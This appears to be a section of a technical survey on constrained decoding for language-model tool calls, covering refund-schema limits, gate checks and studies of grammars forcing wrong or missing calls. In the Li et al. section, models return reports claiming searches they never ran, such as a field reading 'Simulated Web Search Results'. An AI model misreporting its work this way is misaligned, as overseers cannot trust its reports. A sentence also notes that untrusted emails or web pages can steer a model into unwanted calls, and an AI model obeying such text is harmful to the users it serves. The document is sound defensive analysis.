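A call can match the schema and still contain wrong values. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small autoregressive model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, schedule 200 meetings through a calendar tool. Every call matched the schema, both when only the prompt asked for JSON and when a grammar enforced the schema, but the share of correct calls was 91.5% with the prompt alone and 48.0% with the grammar. In 102 of the 104 failures with the grammar, only the duration was wrong. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid booking for 180 minutes. DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell by a similar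 amount when a decoder fixed its field order, although all its calls were valid.

### The schema as a limit on harm

Ray's schema accepted any duration of at least one minute. A stricter one would have excluded some of the wrong bookings. If $h(y)$ is the harm a call $y$ can do and the system bounds what reaches the tool, then no single call can do more harm than

$$\max_{y\in V}h(y).$$

This limit holds however bad the model is, and developers can lower it by removing dangerous calls from $V$. Suppose the shop has added two fields to its refund tool: `amount_cents`, for partial refunds, and `message`, a text for the customer. At first, both accept anything of the right type. The shop then tightens the schema in three stages:

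| Change | A call it excludes | A harmful call it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| `amount_cents` can be at most 5,000 | a refund of €4,800 for a €48 order | a €48 refund with the invented reason "Approved by manager" |
| `reason` must come from a list of four | that invented reason | a refund whose message reveals another customer's address |
| `message` no longer exists | any text the model composed | a €48 refund for somebody else's order |

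The result is:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
    "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"]},
    "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000},
    "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "late", "missing", "other"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "currency", "amount_cents", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
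}
```

For each order number, this schema allows $2\times5000\times4=40{,}000$ combinations of values, none worth more than 50 euros or dollars. With free text, the number was practically unlimited. The cap on the amount applies to each call separately, so a hundred valid calls can still pay out 5,000 euros.

Where the software enforces the cap also matters. If the shop owes a customer €80, the model starts to write `8000` cents. A mask that works digit by digit allows `800` but no fourth digit, because that would exceed the cap of 5,000, so the number ends there and the customer gets €8. A validator would have rejected `8000`, and the application could have passed the case to an employee. If exceeding a limit should mean asking a person, the limit belongs in the validator, not in the sampler's grammar. Similarly, the list of reasons needs `other`, because without it the model has to choose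 a false reason when no other reason applies.

### Checks that need the shop's records

No fixed schema can express whether order 48213 belongs to this customer, because the answer is in the shop's database. The gate has to look it up. Let $\sigma$ be the current state of the shop's records and the customer's session, and let $C(y,\sigma)$ be true if the call passes every check against them. The stronger bound is then

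$$Y\in\{y\in V: C(y,\sigma)\}\cup\{\bot\}.$$

For the refund tool, the checks might be:

| What the schema leaves open | Check at the gate |
|---|---|
| Does the order belong to this customer? | compare the order's owner with the logged-in account, not with a name in the conversation |
| Did the customer pay in this currency? | read the currency from the order |
| Is this much money still refundable? | subtract earlier refunds from the payment |
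| Does the refund follow the shop's policy? | apply the return period and other rules in code |
| Has this account had too many refunds? | count them by account and by day |
| Does the customer want this refund? | show the order and amount, and ask for confirmation |

Two refund calls that arrive at the same time could both pass the check on the remaining amount, so the tool should check the amount and record the refund in a single database transaction.

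Some of these checks can replace a field. If code reads the currency from the order, the model doesn't need to supply it and can't get it wrong. The server can also build a new schema for each customer that lists only that customer's order numbers. This prevents refunds on other customers' orders, but a constrained decoder may then replace a mistyped order number with another of the customer's own. The list can also be out of date by the time the call arrives, so the gate should still check ownership.

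A schema-valid call can still violate a company's policy. According to *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), BFCL doesn't test policy compliance, but the original Tau-bench added it. Untrusted text that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, can also steer the model into an unwanted call that matches the schema.

### When forcing a valid call does harm

One safety argument against constrained decoding is that it can remove a useful warning. If a model misinterprets a request and also gets the call's format wrong, a validator stops the call. Constrained decoding forces the output into the schema, so the call runs despite the misinterpretation.

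Ray's main experiment supports this argument. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters solved short puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects, with and without a grammar. The table compares them with the two diffusion models in Cao and colleagues' BFCL test, where fields could come in any order:

| Models | Valid and right: no constraint | Valid and right: constraint | Valid but wrong: no constraint | Valid but wrong: constraint |
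|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models, Ray | 12.0% | 11.0% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| LLaDA2.2 | 80.7% | 81.6% | 14.3% | 18.4% |
| DiffusionGemma | 76.6% | 81.6% | 13.7% | 18.4% |

For the small models, the grammar added no right calls and turned almost every blocked output into a wrong call that would run. LLaDA2.2 gained about one right call for every four or five wrong ones. DiffusionGemma was the only model that gained more right calls than wrong ones, and the difference was slight. These are net changes, since a constraint can also alter calls that were already valid.

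Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the tool. Let $r$ be the share of newly valid calls that are right, $g$ the benefit of a right call and $h$ the harm of a wrong one. Forcing a call is better than sending nothing if

$$r\,g>(1-r)\,h.$$

With $r$ at about 0.18 for LLaDA2.2, a right call would have to do at least 4.5 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. That is plausible for a weather lookup but not for a refund. Another alternative to constrained decoding, besides sending nothing, is to retry. If the retried calls were right as often as LLaDA2.2's other valid calls, about 85% would be right, which is better than the constrained decoder's result. Requests that fail the first time are probably harder than average, so the real advantage would be smaller.

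A malformed call can still contain the right decision. The file edits that Ronacher examined usually did. On Ray's logic puzzles, the grammar raised the share of answers that were both correct and usable from 27.2% to 33.3%, because the models had often put the right value in a malformed object.

The timing of the constraint also affects accuracy. In a smaller test with four models, Ray let each model solve the problem freely and then put the answer in JSON. The models got 40.7% of answers right this way, compared with 26.8% when the grammar allowed only the answer from the start. Almost all outputs were valid in both cases. An agent that reasons freely before its tool call already follows the first approach.

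### Giving the model a way to decline

Forced calls are most obviously dangerous when the customer needs no call. Suppose a customer asks how long refunds take, and the model assigns a 60% probability to no call, 30% to a refund and 10% to a replacement. If the grammar requires a call, the refund's probability rises to $0.3/0.4$, or 75%. The usual solution is to include "no call" among the permitted outputs, which leaves the refund at 30%.

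In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Fast-dLLM v2 scored 99% on requests that needed no call, mainly because its calls were malformed. This is the clearest example of malformed output acting as a safeguard, and a grammar that required a valid call would reduce the score to zero. However, few teams would deploy a model that is safe only because it can't write a call.

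In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested whether a "no call" option solves the problem. Three small autoregressive models from the Qwen3 family each saw 200 requests twice, once with ten tools that included a suitable one and once with ten that didn't. The prompt always allowed the answer "None". The models could write up to 256 tokens without a grammar, while the grammar restricted them to the ten tool names or "None".

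| Model | Language | Correctly declined: free | Correctly declined: grammar | Right tool: free | Right tool: grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | English | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Korean | 64.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | English | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Korean | 73.0% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
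| 4 billion parameters | English | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | Korean | 58.2% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

The grammar helped every model pick the right tool, but in four of the six rows the models declined much less often with it. Every failure to decline under the grammar named a tool, whereas some of the failures without it were unreadable, and a gate would have stopped them. The 4-billion-parameter model had the largest gains in tool choice, which came mostly from cutting the answer off after one line. Lee marked an answer wrong if it named two tools, which probably penalised longer answers.

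Lee also compared the grammar with unconstrained answers that stopped after the first line. In 698 cases, the model correctly declined only with the grammar. Without it, 545 of those cases had no readable answer, so the grammar mostly fixed the format and did little to improve the model's judgment about when to decline.

These results come from small models choosing tools that take no arguments, and the prompts for unanswerable requests included two examples answered "None". Larger models may lose less. Still, a "no call" option is clearly necessary but not always sufficient. In an exploratory analysis in the same paper, the grammar's effect on declining depended strongly on how much probability it had ruled out for the first token, but only when that share was above roughly one half. As an additional safeguard, a server could record the share and send nothing when it is high, although Lee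 didn't test this.

Parallel generation adds a difficulty of its own. Suppose a diffusion model gives "no call" a probability of 0.4 and one particular refund 0.6, and that the two outputs differ at ten positions. Factorised prediction then gives each "no call" token 0.4 and each refund token 0.6. If joint inference fills all ten positions in one pass, it chooses "no call" with probability

$$\frac{0.4^{10}}{0.4^{10}+0.6^{10}}\approx1.7\%.$$

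A retry loop that drew the ten tokens separately would have the same bias. The server can avoid this bias by having the model first decide, in a separate pass, whether to make a call, and then fill in the arguments. Apparently no one has published tests of this on diffusion models.

Sometimes the agent should ask a question instead of calling a tool. *Agent-Reflex* describes ToolSandbox, a benchmark that includes tasks the agent can't solve with its tools and should ask about. The permitted outputs should therefore include a message to the customer as well as silence.

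### When a JSON schema blocks the tool call

A grammar can also leave out the tool call itself. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a business agent that had to look up information and then return a JSON report. When developers enabled both the tools and a schema for the report, the agent returned well-formed reports without looking anything up.

They then tested six open-weight autoregressive models, with 20 to 397 billion parameters, and one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini. Every task needed outside information, and each model ran five rounds per setting:

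| Setting | Open-weight models: runs with a tool call | GPT-5.4-mini: runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 100% | 100% |
| Tools and a JSON schema for the report | 0% | 100% |

The test had only five rounds, but Li and colleagues traced the cause in SGLang's code. The server compiled the report's schema into a grammar and applied the grammar's mask to the whole response. The Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, and a JSON object can't start with one. Strings inside the object may contain angle brackets, but text in a string doesn't trigger a tool. The models could therefore write a report but not a tool call, no matter how much probability they gave the tag.

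The mask also explains why the usual remedies failed. The number of calls stayed at zero with a schema of one to three fields, with prompts that told the model to search, and with the server setting that requires a tool call. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, because the mask applies after the model computes its scores. Li and colleagues also suggest that models may prioritize the schema over the action, but the mask is enough to explain the missing calls.

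Some of the resulting reports were misleading. One model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and another set `need_search` to true without searching. A validator would accept both if the schema allowed those fields and values.

The fix was to run the model first with tools and no schema, then again with the schema and no tools. Tool use returned to 100% and all reports matched the schema, but this required an extra model call. A grammar that allowed either a tool call or a final report at each turn should also work. The same problem applies to diffusion models, because joint inference over an automaton that accepts only reports would also exclude every tool call.

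### Repairing a request that valid calls left unfulfilled

An agent can make only valid calls and still not do what the user asked. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (Xia, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from office software. In Linear, a task tracker, an agent worked on labels but never attached the requested one to the task. In Slack, it posted a message that mentioned a colleague in plain text, when the request required a structured mention.

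Their method, ReCommit, dates from September 2026 and uses a diffusion model to propose which operations a failed task needed. LLaDA-8B receives the request, the failed attempt and a list of operations, each with a one-token code, followed by eight blanks. In a single pass, it predicts a code for every blank. If $p_j(e)$ is the probability of operation $e$ at blank $j$, its combined score is

$$q_e=1-\prod_{j=1}^{8}\big(1-p_j(e)\big).$$

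An operation with a probability of 0.5 at one blank, 0.4 at another and zero elsewhere would score $1-0.5\times0.6=0.7$. The order of the operations doesn't matter at this stage, so predicting the blanks independently is less of a problem than it would be in a finished call.

ReCommit uses the scores to rank sets of permitted operations. An autoregressive model, Qwen3-8B, then makes two attempts at writing the calls for each set. One attempt fills in a structure that code derives from the tools' schemas, and the other writes the calls more freely. If the software rejects some of the calls, ReCommit removes them and runs the rest again from the original state.

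Xia and colleagues tested this on 631 failed attempts from four office services. The strongest competing method with an 8-billion-parameter model diagnosed each failure and regenerated the calls.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Requests recovered | Average time for all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCommit | 3 | 139 (22.0%) | 33.6 s |
| Best 8B competitor | 3 | 79 (12.5%) | 86.7 s |
| Best 32B competitor | 3 | 163 (25.8%) | 350.4 s |
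| ReCommit | 13 | 155 (24.6%) | 158.7 s |
| Best 8B competitor | 13 | 95 (15.1%) | 325.7 s |
| Best 32B competitor | 13 | 204 (32.3%) | 1,528.3 s |

Writing and running the calls took nearly all the time, since the diffusion pass and the ranking took only 0.113 seconds. Replacing LLaDA-8B with an autoregressive model that scored each operation separately lowered recovery by 5.1 percentage points, although that version also ranked the sets differently.

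With three attempts allowed, 89.5% of ReCommit's attempts ran without a rejected call, but it recovered only 22.0% of the requests. With 13 attempts, it left 167 calendar requests unfulfilled, even though at least one attempt at each had run without an error.

These recovery rates would be hard to match in a live shop. The benchmark counts a request as recovered if any attempt passes a hidden check. It resets the software before each attempt, which a shop can't do after paying a refund. A shop could try the repairs on a copy of its system, but it would still need its own way to tell which one worked.

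### Asking whether the action explains the task

A system could also compare several valid calls before it sends one. Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, use a diffusion model's ability to fill blanks anywhere in a text. They hide parts of the task and measure how well the model can restore them given the action, rather than how likely the action is given the task.

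Suppose a customer writes "Please send a new one", and the candidates are a refund and a replacement. If the model sees the replacement call, it should find the hidden words easier to predict than if it sees the refund. For a task with tokens $u_j$, a history $s$ and a candidate action $a$, the score is

$$\phi(a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac1{|B_m|}\sum_{j\in B_m}\log p_\theta(u_j\mid s,a,\tilde u^{(m)}),$$

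where $B_m$ is the set of positions hidden in round $m$ and $\tilde u^{(m)}$ is the task with those positions blanked. The sampler then favours actions with higher scores.

The method is meant to stop diffusion agents from repeating an action that has just failed, which they often do. Qiu and colleagues took 208 such moments from ALFWorld, a simulated household, and replaced the agent's goal with ten others. The goal had little effect on LLaDA-8B, whose preference between the failed action and an alternative changed in only 6.6% of comparisons, compared with 44.4% for the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B.

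If the model inflates an action's probability by the same factor $e^{\varepsilon(s,a)}$ whatever the task, reverse scoring removes the distortion. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the task given the action is

$$p(u\mid s,a)=\frac{p(u\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,u)}{\sum_{u'}p(u'\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,u')}.$$

The factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The argument assumes that the model's forward and reverse predictions are consistent with each other, which training doesn't guarantee.

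In 13 of 16 test settings, reverse scoring gave a higher average success rate than taking the first valid action. LLaDA-8B's largest gain was on ALFWorld, from 8.7% to 16.2%. Scoring the same candidates in the usual direction generally did worse, so the improvement didn't come only from having more candidates. Success rates are still low, and each candidate needs several extra passes.

Qiu and colleagues ran their tests in text-based games and simulated environments, not on JSON tool calls. For a refund, reverse scoring might catch a wrong tool or a miscopied order number, since either makes the customer's message harder to reconstruct. But it only ranks the candidates it receives, so if all of them are wrong, a wrong one still ranks first unless "no call" is among them. It also doesn't check whether the customer's story is true, because a refund call fits a false report of a broken parcel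 as well as a real one.
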